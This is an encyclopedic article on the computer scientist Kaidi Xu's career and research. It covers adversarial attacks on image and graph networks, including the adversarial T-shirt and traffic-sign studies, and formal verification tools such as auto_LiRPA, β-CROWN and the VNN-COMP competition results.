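# Kaidi Xu: career and research on the reliability of neural networks

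## Career, collaborators and stated aims

Kaidi Xu (許凱第) is a computer scientist who studies how neural networks fail and how to tell in advance whether they will. A neural network is a program that learns a task, such as telling road signs apart or answering questions, from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Xu is an associate professor of data science at City University of Hong Kong. His official university biography, *Professor Kaidi XU*, lists his field as "Trustworthy AI", with three lines of work: practical adversarial attacks, which change an input so that a network gets it wrong; formal verification, which proves that a network cannot go wrong within stated limits; and uncertainty quantification, which scores how likely a model's answer is to be wrong.

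Xu helped develop a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from person-detecting software, work that newspaper readers may have come across. He also helped build α,β-CROWN, an open-source program that proves properties of neural networks, and verification researchers are more likely to know him for that.

### Education and posts

Xu received his bachelor's degree in computer science from Sichuan University in 2015 and his master's from the University of Florida in 2017, according to *Can We Trust AI?* (Xu, 2021), the notice for a lecture he gave near the end of his doctorate. Both of the 2017 papers in dblp's *Kaidi Xu*, a publication list in a computer-science bibliography, are about hashing, a way of giving images short codes so that a computer can find similar ones quickly. One applied it to microscope images of tissue. The Florida work had little to do with AI failures. Xiaoshuang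 Shi, the first author of both 2017 papers, was still writing papers with Xu in 2024, by then on the uncertainty of language models.

Xu did his PhD at Northeastern University in Boston, in the laboratory of Xue "Shelley" Lin, who had arrived there in January 2017. Northeastern University's *Xue "Shelley" Lin* lists her research focus as secure machine learning, deep learning on small devices, and systems that join computers to physical machinery. Xu's early papers with her are on the first two subjects, some about attacking networks and others about shrinking them to fit on cheap hardware. He finished in 2021. Northeastern University's *ECE PhD Student Wins 2021 VNN-COMP Award* gives the field of his degree as computer engineering, though Drexel later wrote "computer science".

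Xu planned research internships at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in spring 2020 and at Tencent Media Lab that summer, according to a copy of his homepage, where he wrote both notices in the future tense. There is a slight hint that he went. NDHU's *Xu, Kaidi*, a library record at National Dong Hwa University in Taiwan, lists "Internships" among the subject headings for his dissertation, along with "COVID-19".

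Xu was an assistant professor at Drexel University in Philadelphia from 2021 to 2025, and then took up the post in Hong Kong. Drexel's website still listed him as an assistant professor in May 2026.

### Collaborators

Xu did most of his verification research with one team, whose members are connected largely through Huan Zhang. Cho-Jui Hsieh supervised Zhang's PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to *Huan Zhang* (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign), Zhang completed the degree in 2020, was a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon University from January 2021 to July 2023, and has been an assistant professor at Illinois since August 2023. At Carnegie Mellon, he worked under Zico Kolter.

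According to the author lists in dblp, Zhang was the first of them to publish with Xu. He and Lin are both on a paper about attacks that Xu and his co-authors posted in August 2018, while Zhang was still Hsieh's student. Zhang and Xu may have met through IBM, since Zhang held an IBM doctoral fellowship from 2018 and two of their co-authors, Sijia Liu and Pin-Yu Chen, were IBM researchers. Hsieh first appears as Xu's co-author in February 2020, on the paper behind auto_LiRPA, software that computes guaranteed limits on what a network can output. Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana of Columbia University followed in November 2020. Kolter joined in March 2021 with the paper on β-CROWN, a refinement of the same approach, two months after Zhang had moved to his group. These dates suggest that Xu came to work with Hsieh and Kolter through Zhang.

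By that summer they were all on one team. The award certificate from VNN-COMP (2021), the yearly international competition for neural network verifiers, lists Zhang and Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, Xu and Lin at Northeastern, Shiqi Wang and Jana at Columbia, and Hsieh, Zhouxing Shi and Yihan Wang at UCLA. Zhang, Xu and Shiqi Wang come first, with asterisks that usually mark equal contributions.

However, Zhang led the development of α,β-CROWN, according to his biography in *How Can We Trust a Black-box?*, a talk from his years at Carnegie Mellon. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page, his group at Illinois now develops the program, which won five times in a row from 2021 to 2025. Xu's biography lists only the first four wins. Xu may have stepped back from the team by 2025, or his biography may just be out of date.

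Xu's collaborators on attacks were mostly different from those on verification. He wrote *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2020) with Gaoyuan Zhang, who was not part of the verification team, and other colleagues from Northeastern, IBM and MIT. They had posted a first version in October 2019, so the work was under way before his planned internship at the MIT-IBM laboratory. A later partnership began when Qi Alfred Chen, who studies the security of self-driving cars at the University of California, Irvine, invited Xu to speak there in October 2021. Their first joint publication, a poster on hiding objects from such cars, came out in 2022.

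That bibliography also lists many articles on radio beamforming, relay stations and vehicle networks by a Kaidi Xu who writes with Yunlong Cai, Lajos Hanzo and Geoffrey Ye Li. This is almost certainly a different person with the same name, because the subjects and co-authors hardly overlap with those of the Kaidi Xu described here. Counting every paper in the bibliography would therefore probably overstate Xu's output.

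### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. Northeastern University's *This T-shirt could make you invisible to deep neural networks* describes a case that people in the field often cite, in which researchers showed that a few well-placed stickers could make an AI system read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45".

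A toy version shows how this can happen. Take a classifier that looks at pictures of only three pixels, whose brightness x₁, x₂ and x₃ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let it compute the score

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.1

The classifier labels a picture "stop sign" if the score is above zero and "speed limit" otherwise. A picture with pixel brightnesses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 scores 0.2, so it is labelled "stop sign", which we can suppose is correct. If we darken the first and third pixels by 0.05 and brighten the second by the same amount, the score becomes 1.10 − 1.35 + 0.25 − 0.1 = −0.1, and the label changes to "speed limit". A person would barely see the difference, since each pixel changed by only a twentieth of its range, but every change lowered the score. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so many more small changes can add up.

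Whether a classifier is safe from this depends on which changes an attacker may make. The perturbation set contains every changed input that a test or proof covers. A common choice is every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some number ε (epsilon). A changed image x′ belongs to the set around the original x if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. The flipped picture lies in the set for ε = 0.05. The set should be small enough that the right answer is the same for every image in it, because otherwise a changed label might be correct.

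Suppose that an attacker searches the set for ε = 0.05. Darkening or brightening all three pixels by 0.05 leaves the score at 0.2, because the losses and gains cancel. Picking pictures from the set at random works about once in 36 tries, so an attacker who makes twenty random tries is more likely than not to find nothing, even though the set contains an adversarial example. One wrong answer is enough to prove the network unsafe, but a failed attack does not prove it safe, because the search may have missed an adversarial example.

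A proof of safety must cover every picture in the set, and there are infinitely many. For the toy classifier, arithmetic can do this without testing any of them. The score can fall by at most ε × (2 + 3 + 1), or 6ε. With ε = 0.03 that is 0.18, which is less than the original picture's margin of 0.2, so no picture in the set can flip the label. Verification means proving mathematically, as here, that the output keeps a stated property over the whole perturbation set.

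Real networks pass the input through many layers, and the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so no simple sum gives the worst case. Zhang describes how the team instead computed bounds on the output that are guaranteed to hold for any input change of limited size. If the lower bound on the score is above zero, the label is safe. But the bounds may be loose. If a cruder method showed only that the toy score falls by no more than 0.25 at ε = 0.03, the lower bound would be −0.05, and we would have neither a proof that the label is safe nor an adversarial example. Much of the work in verification goes into such cases.

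The proof also applies only to the inputs in its set. The proof for ε = 0.03 is correct, but the label still flips at 0.05. It also does not cover a sign that the camera sees at an angle, because turning a picture can change single pixels by much more than 0.03.

### What Xu has said about his aims

Xu gave his fullest public account of his aims in "Can We Trust AI?", an online lecture for the New Jersey Institute of Technology on 15 February 2021 that shares its title with his dissertation. He begins the abstract with a worry that attacks on networks in security-critical applications "may result in disastrous consequences". He then says the field should use adversarial examples both to build robust systems and to explain what networks do. His example of the second use is an attack that changes pixels in groups and is meant to show which parts of an image matter to the network.

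In the lecture, he defines an adversarial example narrowly, as one where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. The usual definition accepts any wrong label. The toy example follows the usual definition, but it has only two labels, so the two definitions are equivalent there.

A month later he gave the talk again for the University of Central Florida, with a slightly revised abstract. The March version, *Can We Trust AI?* (Xu, 2021), replaces "adversarial machine learning" with "trustworthy machine learning" and drops a part on making graph neural networks (networks that work on sets of linked items) resistant to attack. It still covers attacks on digital images, then the T-shirt attack, and then linear bound propagation, or LiRPA, which encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input.

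In both abstracts, Xu claims that LiRPA "can guarantee the test accuracy of a model" under given limits on the perturbation. This guarantee covers only the images tested. If the method proves the correct label safe for 600 of 1,000 test images, no attacker who stays within those limits can push accuracy on the 1,000 images below 60%. The guaranteed figure can be far below the accuracy the network would really achieve, because some of the other 400 images may be safe but not proven so. This is a modest answer to the question in the title, and Xu did not offer a general one in either abstract.

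Lin has explained why a laboratory that wants secure systems tries to break them. "The ultimate goal of our research is to design secure deep-learning systems," she told Northeastern University when it reported on the T-shirt, and she said the first step was to measure their weaknesses. Xu's lecture follows the same order, moving from weaknesses to secure design.

He has since put more of his public effort into verification. In 2022 he was a main speaker at a tutorial on it at the AAAI conference and helped organize a workshop on it at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. In November 2024 Xu and Wang (2024) presented a poster on verified neural networks for power grids at a meeting of the US National Science Foundation. Ren Wang, of the Illinois Institute of Technology, has written with Xu since 2021. They proposed to build the grid's physical laws into the proof and to design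 networks around the way the grid's parts connect, a much more definite aim than the "security-critical applications" of 2021.

Xu's current staff biography in Hong Kong lists formal verification first and attacks second, the reverse of the order in the 2021 speaker's note. It omits certified defenses and model compression, and adds uncertainty quantification. The university says his work "bridges rigorous theoretical guarantees with practical AI robustness solutions", a pairing of theory and practice that also appears in the lecture. City University of Hong Kong's *Kaidi XU*, a separate research profile, adds health care and foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots) to his interests.

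Some of his recent papers come closer to public debates about AI. He co-wrote a 2026 technical paper on the safety alignment of language models, meaning methods that make them refuse harmful requests. He also co-wrote a 2024 position paper on how far such models deserve trust, but it has about seventy authors and is poor evidence of what any one of them thinks. Xu appears to have given no interview and made no statement of his own on AI risk, regulation or alignment, so his views on them are unknown.

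## Finding inputs that make a network fail

In most of Xu's doctoral papers on attacks, the researchers define what counts as a failure, specify which changes an attacker may make, and search among those changes for one that causes a failure. If the attack is meant to work in the physical world, they then test it with real objects and a camera.

The search usually relies on gradients. In the three-pixel classifier, the weights 2, −3 and 1 show which way to push each pixel. For a deep network, a computer can calculate how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel of a particular image, and the list of these responses is the gradient. The attacker takes a small step in the most damaging direction, computes the gradient again and repeats. This requires full access to the network, which researchers have for the models they download but outsiders rarely have for a commercial product.

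### StrAttack

A widely used attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, usually called C&W, looks for the smallest overall change that produces a chosen wrong label. It tends to alter nearly every pixel by a tiny amount, which says little about why the attack works. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, divided the image into small square regions and made the search favour changes confined to a few of them. Their attack, StrAttack, solves

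minimize f(x₀ + δ, t) + γ D(δ) + τ Σ ‖δ_G‖₂

Here x₀ is the original image, δ is the change, and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. The term f is small when the network gives that label, and D is the squared size of the whole change. The last term adds up the length of the change within each region G. The numbers γ and τ set the weights of these two penalties, and no pixel may change by more than ε.

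The last term is new. Suppose an attacker makes a change of length 0.01 in each of 100 regions. If the penalty is the sum of the squared lengths, it comes to 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, while a single change of length 1 in one region has a penalty of 1, so spreading the change out greatly lowers the penalty. If the penalty is the sum of the lengths, it is 1 in both cases. Spreading the change out no longer lowers the penalty, and the search concentrates on the regions where a change has the most effect.

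On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, both attacks always succeeded. C&W changed about 263,000 values per image on average, nearly all of them, while StrAttack changed about 52,000. But StrAttack made larger changes to the values it altered, and its biggest single change averaged 0.075 of the brightness range, against 0.03 for C&W. C&W's many tiny changes also contributed to its success. When the team deleted the smallest ones until the two attacks altered equally many pixels, only 6.7% of the C&W examples still worked.

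Xu and colleagues tested whether the changed regions were meaningful by comparing them with class activation maps, heat maps that estimate which parts of an image a network relied on for a label. They computed how much of each change, by size, lay inside the important regions, and the score averaged 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for C&W over 500 images. They concede that the improvement looks small on a second measure, based on the sensitivity of single pixels. Because the heat maps are also estimates, the higher score shows that two methods agree about which regions matter, but not why the network uses those regions.

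In the same paper's tests, adversarial training protected a network against pixel changes up to the size used in training, but hardly at all against larger ones. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained the network, which reads handwritten digits, on adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 0.3. StrAttack succeeded on 10% of images at that limit and on 99% at 0.4, where two other attacks did nearly as well.

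### Graphs, and a defence

Xu also worked on attacks against graph neural networks. On Cora, a standard test set of scientific papers linked by citations, such a network predicts each paper's topic from its words and links, given the correct topics of only 140 papers. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the attacker can add or delete links but not change the words. The number of changed links is capped, normally at 5% of the number in the original graph.

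If sⱼ = 1 means "change link j" and sⱼ = 0 means "leave it", the attacker's problem is

minimize Σ fᵢ(s), with s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ b and every sⱼ equal to 0 or 1

where fᵢ is low when the network mislabels paper i, and b is the number of changes allowed. Gradients are little help with yes-or-no choices, because there is no such thing as changing a link slightly. The team therefore let each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. They then treated the results as probabilities, drew several sets of actual changes from them and kept the most damaging set.

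This raised the error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. A simpler method, which deletes links within a topic and adds links between topics, raised it to only 18.9% with the same number of changes. On Citeseer, a similar collection, the error rate rose from 28.9% to 36.0%.

The team then built a defence, adversarial training, which repeatedly uses the attack to search for the most harmful link changes and adjusts the network's weights to perform well despite them. On Cora, error under attack fell from 28.0% to 22.0%, while error on the unaltered graph stayed at about 18%. The defended network also had 32 internal units instead of 16, so some of the gain might have come from its size.

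As with the digits, the defence worked less well against attacks that exceeded the limits used in training. When Xu and colleagues trained a network against changes to 5% of links and then changed 10%, its error was 32.1%, hardly better than the 32.7% of a network with no defence. Training against changes to 20% helped with large attacks but raised the error on the unaltered graph to 21.3%. The team had no verified bounds, so a better attack than the ones they tried might do more damage.

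### The adversarial T-shirt

The T-shirt is a physical attack, an adversarial example made as a real object and filmed by a camera. It targets object detectors, networks that draw boxes around the things in a picture and label each box. The attack succeeds in a video frame if the detector draws no "person" box around the wearer. The team attacked two well-known research detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN.

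Researchers had already fooled networks with stickers on stop signs, and a group at KU Leuven in Belgium had hidden people from a detection network by having them hold up a printed cardboard square. A flat, stiff object is fairly easy to plan for because the whole pattern grows, shrinks, turns or tilts together as the camera moves, and a few numbers can describe these changes. A T-shirt also wrinkles, so one part of the pattern can stretch while another disappears into a fold, and the arrangement changes with every step.

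Xu and colleagues measured the folding. They filmed people walking in a shirt printed with a checkerboard, whose corners software can find reliably, and recorded where each corner moved between frames. They then fitted a thin plate spline, a formula for smooth bending. It gives the sideways movement of a point at position (φ, ψ) as

Δ = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), where U(r) = r² log r

and a second formula of the same form gives the vertical movement. The first three terms shift, stretch or tilt the whole pattern, as they would a flat sign. The sum adds local bending, with rᵢ the distance from the point to the i-th checkerboard corner. With these formulas, the team could bend any candidate pattern on the computer the way the real cloth had bent.

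A pattern tuned to a single frame would probably fail in the next one, so the team looked for a pattern that worked well on average over many frames, folds, distances and lighting conditions. They also included random colour errors, because a printer does not reproduce colours exactly. In the 2019 version of the paper, modelling the folds raised success in digital tests from 52% to 79% against YOLOv2, and from 36% to 65% against Faster R-CNN.

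However, a pattern that works well on average can still work poorly against one detector. When the team designed one pattern for both detectors by averaging, it fooled YOLOv2 in 69% of frames but Faster R-CNN in only 41%. Designing for whichever detector was currently harder to fool gave rates of 65% and 60%.

The results for the shirt changed between the paper's first version, in October 2019, and the conference version, in 2020. Both sets of figures below are for YOLOv2.

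| | October 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern added to video on a computer | 79% | 74% |
| Printed shirt, filmed | 63% | 57% |
| Leuven pattern printed on a shirt, filmed | 27% | 18% |

Northeastern University's statement that the shirt worked "more than 60 percent of the time" almost certainly comes from the 2019 version of the paper, where the figure was 63%. The final figure is 57%, an average over quite different settings. Xu and colleagues report 64% indoors, 47% outdoors and 59% in places they had not used for the design. Success also depended on the wearer's pose and distance, the camera angle, and whether anything covered the pattern.

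A 57% success rate means YOLOv2 still detected the wearer in 43% of frames, and an operator who wants to know whether anyone walked past may need only a few of those. A shirt designed to fool one of the two detectors also fooled the other in only about one frame in ten, even in digital tests.

Peng (2019) reported that a website was selling shirts with the Leuven pattern within a week of its release in April 2019. David Ha, then a researcher at Google, remarked that the shirts would be useless against any system that did not use some variant of YOLOv2.

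Press coverage of Xu's shirt mostly got the numbers right but was less accurate about what they meant. VentureBeat's *Researchers fool person detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt* repeated the 79% and 63% figures but described the people in the design videos as "virtual", although the team had filmed real people. It also called a 65% success rate "only slightly better than chance", which is unfair because a detector does not miss half of all people in ordinary clothes. The reporter doubted that the shirt would fool the detectors sold by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This was a reasonable guess, but neither the reporter nor Xu's team had tested it.

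Later work has superseded the shirt's figures. Hu, Huang and colleagues pointed out that printed patches can lose most of their effect when the camera angle changes, and instead covered whole garments with a pattern in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022). By 2025 researchers were filming wearers as they turned in a full circle. In one such test, described in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), the same shirt and trousers defeated several defences. The camouflage clothing in *AdvTiles* (2026) succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles, indoors and outdoors.

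The 57% and 90% success rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different detectors and may have scored success differently. The 2025 test counted a frame as a success if no "person" box matched the wearer's position closely enough, so a frame with only a badly placed box also counted. Still, a pattern that works from all sides removes one of the shirt's main weaknesses.

### From research models to commercial products

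Xu later worked with Qi Alfred Chen and Chen's Irvine colleague Ningfei Wang on whether such attacks matter outside the laboratory. A self-driving car's software tracks objects across frames, plans a path and controls the vehicle, so an error in one frame may not affect the driving. In 2023, Wang, Xu, Chen and two colleagues tested this for attacks that hide objects. They found that an attack can make the detector miss its object more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on the driving, according to the summary in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026).

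For their next study, which appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2025, they and three more colleagues tested attacks from earlier academic papers on the traffic sign recognition systems of production cars. Some attacks hid a real sign, and others made the car register a sign that was not there. An attack could work every time against a particular function of a particular system, but it often failed on other systems, and overall success was much lower than the earlier papers had suggested.

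The team traced much of the difference to the fact that many commercial systems remember a sign for a stretch of road after recognizing it, even if the camera loses sight of it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed during the whole approach, while one who wants to plant a false sign may need to succeed only briefly.

Suppose a car films a sign in 30 frames, one recognition is enough to keep the sign in memory, and the frames are independent. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames hides it in all 30 with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A false sign that is recognized in only 10% of frames gets into memory with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Real frames are not independent, since each looks much like the one before, and a careful system would require more than one recognition. The true gap is therefore probably smaller, but hiding a sign is still harder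 than planting a false one. Wang and his co-authors measured success in a way that accounts for this memory, and some of their conclusions contradict claims in earlier papers.

A later attack by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) fits this pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, which Chen co-authored but Xu did not, used images that look to people like logos or graffiti but that a car registers as a traffic sign. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the systems of two leading car brands, and averaged 83.3% over the team's wider physical tests. In simulations of the whole driving system, it caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while the older attacks used for comparison never did. The low overall success rates in the NDSS study therefore show that a success rate measured on a research model is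 a poor guide to a commercial product, not that commercial systems are safe, and the danger from false signs can be high.

Work on defences has mostly used research models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign with printed bars covering about 19% of its surface. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances, between 76 and 458 centimetres, and ran each photograph through four networks. Ordinary versions of the networks read the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 cases, and versions trained with the new defence did so in 12. This was a small test of one sign, and the longest distance was about the length of a car. The attackers also designed the bars to fool other, fixed models. It is still unknown how well the defence would work against someone with full access to the defended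 network, which is the condition under which the attacks in Xu's doctoral papers were tested.

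## Proving that a network cannot fail within stated limits

Verification can settle what a failed attack leaves open, one perturbation set at a time. The researcher first writes the desired property as a function f that is positive when the network behaves correctly, such as the score of the right label minus the score of a wrong one. The task is then to prove that

f(x) > 0 for every x in the perturbation set

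As with the three-pixel classifier, a positive lower bound on f proves the property, while a negative one is inconclusive. A complete verifier runs until it proves or disproves the property.

Xu and his collaborators built such a verifier in four steps between 2020 and 2022.

### Linear bounds for any network

Most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without such units the network would be linear, and the arithmetic used for the three-pixel classifier would be enough. Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If the unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αz, with any slope α from 0 to 1. If the input cannot change sign, the ReLU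 is already linear over its range and needs no replacement. The program works back from the output, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the input, whose minimum is easy to compute.

Take f(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.1, so the property holds. The formula subtracts the first ReLU, so a safe lower bound needs the line above it, (x + 1)/2. It adds the second, which needs the line below, α(x − 0.5). Together they give

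f(x) ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0 the right-hand side falls to −0.4 at x = 1, and the proof fails even though the property is true.

Zhang, Hsieh and three others, not including Xu, published a method of this kind called CROWN in 2018, but researchers still had to work out the bounds by hand for each new type of network. Xu, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues automated this step in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). Their software, auto_LiRPA, treats a network as a graph of simple operations and applies a bounding rule to each one, much as standard machine-learning software computes gradients. Xu is the first of the paper's nine authors and shares equal credit with Shi and Zhang.

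The team also used the bounds to train networks that are easier to verify. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their best network had a verified error of 66.62% at ε = 8/255, a record at the time. The software could therefore prove the correct label for only a third of the test images. The network mislabelled 53.71% of the images with no attacker involved, and an attack raised the error to 64.31%. This left only about 2% of the images neither proven correct nor shown to be mislabelled, so the high verified error came mostly from the network itself rather than from loose bounds.

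Training with the bounds worked better on text. The perturbation set contained every version of a sentence with up to six words replaced by synonyms. A normally trained Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, classified the sentiment of 82.0% of test sentences correctly, but the software could prove only 38.7% safe. After training with the bounds, the network classified 78.5% correctly and the software could prove 77.4% safe.

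### Tuning the slopes and splitting into cases

Every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the slope that gives the best bound. In the example, the best slope is α = 0.5, which raises the bound from −0.4 to −0.15. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tuned the slopes using gradients, which attackers also use to alter pixels.

The usual method at the time was linear programming, a technique for optimizing under linear constraints. It finds the best bound for given ranges l and u but cannot improve the ranges. In a deep network, the slopes in early layers affect the ranges in later ones, so tuning the slopes can tighten both the ranges and the bound. Tuning could therefore sometimes give better bounds than linear programming, even though it seems cruder.

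In the example even the best slope fails, and the verifier has to split the problem, which is the idea of branch and bound. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output zero and f(x) = 0.6. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU simply equals x, and

f(x) ≥ 0.6 − x + α(x − 0.5)

With α = 1 the right-hand side is exactly 0.1. Both cases are positive, so the proof is complete. The verifier has to tune α again after the split, since the old value of 0.5 would still give −0.15.

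In a real network, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input can change sign, computes a bound for each of the two cases, and splits again any case whose bound is still negative. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so Xu and his co-authors processed 200 or 400 at once on a graphics processor (GPU), which linear programming could not use effectively. Xu is the first of the paper's seven authors and shares equal credit with Zhang.

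Their method could fail to recognize impossible combinations of splits. Suppose the verifier also splits the example's second ReLU. One of the resulting cases then requires both x < 0 and x ≥ 0.5. A program that only replaces the ReLUs would compute f(x) = 0.6 − 0 + (x − 0.5) = x + 0.1, which falls to −0.9 at x = −1. It would report a possible failure in a case that contains no inputs, and it would have no ReLU left to split. The program could avoid this error here by narrowing the range of x, but in a real network each ReLU's input combines many pixels, so a split does not give a simple range for any one of them. Xu and colleagues proved that bound propagation alone is incomplete for this reason. Their program fell back on linear programming when it got stuck or had 12,000 unsolved cases.

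### Multipliers that enforce the splits

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) closed the gap by building each split into the bound. Xu is the third of seven authors and shares equal credit with Shiqi Wang and Zhang.

For a simpler example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the verifier needs a lower bound on x when x ≥ 0. If it ignores the condition, it gets −1. It can instead subtract βx from x, where the multiplier β is zero or more. When x ≥ 0, βx cannot be negative, so x − βx is at most x, and any lower bound on x − βx is also a lower bound on x. With β = 1, x − βx is 0 everywhere, so the bound rises from −1 to 0, the exact minimum.

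The verifier uses gradients to tune every β along with the slopes. It can stop at any time, because a badly chosen β weakens the bound but never makes it false.

The multipliers also handle the impossible case. Subtracting 1 × (x − 0.5) from x + 0.1 leaves 0.6, which is positive, so the verifier can stop examining the case. With larger multipliers on both conditions, the bound grows without limit, which can happen only if no input satisfies both conditions. β-CROWN therefore needs no linear programming to be complete.

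The team tested it on 100 verification problems for a small CIFAR-10 network called Base, with a limit of one hour each.

| Method | Average time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound with linear programming | 2,368 s | 36% |
| Fast and Complete | 695 s | 17% |
| β-CROWN, same rule for choosing splits | 226 s | 6% |
| β-CROWN, newer rule for choosing splits | 118 s | 3% |

The comparison of 118 seconds with 695 overstates what β alone contributed, because a rule from other researchers for choosing which ReLU to split cut the time from 226 seconds to 118. The times for rival methods also came from their own developers, possibly on different hardware. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three timeouts account for 108 seconds of the 118-second average, so the typical problem took far less time. This is consistent with the team's report that β-CROWN solved over 90% of the problems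 within ten seconds.

β-CROWN also did well when the team stopped it early and kept whatever it had proved. For one network that reads handwritten digits, it verified 70.5% of the test images in about 21 seconds each. A method based on semidefinite programming, which usually gives tight bounds at great cost, had verified 43.4% and needed more than 20 hours per image. An attack showed that no verifier could have exceeded 76.5%.

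### Cutting planes

In 2022 Zhang, Wang, Xu and five others added cutting planes in a method called GCP-CROWN. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that always holds in the real network but does not follow from the straight-line bounds. In the example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is never more than 0.5. The straight-line bounds do not imply this because they treat each ReLU separately. Adding the inequality gives f(x) ≥ 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 without any splitting.

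In a large network, the hard part is finding inequalities that help. The example avoids this difficulty because its inequality nearly restates the property. BICCOS, a 2024 successor that Zhang developed without Xu, derives inequalities from cases the verifier has already verified.

### The competition record

α,β-CROWN combines all of these methods. In VNN-COMP, the organizers run every program on rented computers of equal cost. A program solves a problem by proving the property or by producing an input that violates it. Each correct answer earns 10 points, each wrong one costs 150, and a timeout counts as zero. The best program on each set of problems gets a score of 100, and the others are scaled to match.

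α,β-CROWN won in 2025 with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second with 1,430.2. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track.

In 2026 it won for the sixth time in a row, with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked it ahead of Vibecheck (2,278.6) and the French program PyRAT (1,813.6). It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, gave one answer that the organizers counted as wrong, and left 208 open.

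Xu's part in these wins ended in 2024. He is named on the 2021 award certificate, and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists him as a team member from Drexel. The team lists for 2025 and 2026 name only people from Illinois, and the acknowledgements don't mention him, although a summary table in both reports still includes Drexel. His biography therefore correctly stops at 2024. The later wins belong to Zhang's group, which still builds on methods that Xu helped invent.

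SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then runs auto_LiRPA with tuned slopes, and never splits. It proved 544 properties and found 1,007 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 and found 1,182. This rough comparison suggests that splitting and the later refinements matter much more for proofs than for finding failures.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, may matter more for the future of the field. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Bak also helps organize the competition. Vibecheck tunes slopes in the style of Xu's 2020 work, came within 3% of the winner's score, and gave no wrong answers. The years of specialist work behind α,β-CROWN evidently no longer give it much of a lead.

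Other groups have also adopted the methods. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, implements the techniques of *Fast and Complete* and *Beta-CROWN*. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, offers a support package for α,β-CROWN and helped pay for the computers in the last two competitions.

### Size and time

The networks in the competition are small by current standards. The α,β-CROWN team's own Transformer problems use image classifiers with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), while large language models have many billions. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties at ε = 1/255, with 100 seconds per problem. The team had removed the easy problems, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

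How hard a network is to verify depends only partly on its number of parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the time limit was about twenty minutes per problem, and in some problems only a few pixels could change.

One response is to train networks with verification in mind, as Xu and his co-authors did in 2020. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained networks with the best current methods. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one of them had an ordinary error of 42.8%, about 11 percentage points lower than the 2020 network's, but its verified error of 64.5% was only two points lower.

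Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them (5%) timed out. Timeouts can leave it unclear which network is safer. At ε = 2/255, the software proved 66.0% of images safe for a standard network and timed out on 6.6%. For a wider version, it proved 60.3% safe and timed out on 14.3%. If all the unresolved images were safe, the wider network would have more safe images, 74.6% against 72.6%.

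### Wrong proofs

A verifier is sound if its proofs are always correct. The mathematics behind α,β-CROWN guarantees soundness, but the program can still contain bugs, and it rounds numbers in its calculations. If the computed lower bound is barely above zero, the true bound may be below zero. In 2025 the organizers found inputs that violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another, because the computers rounded differently.

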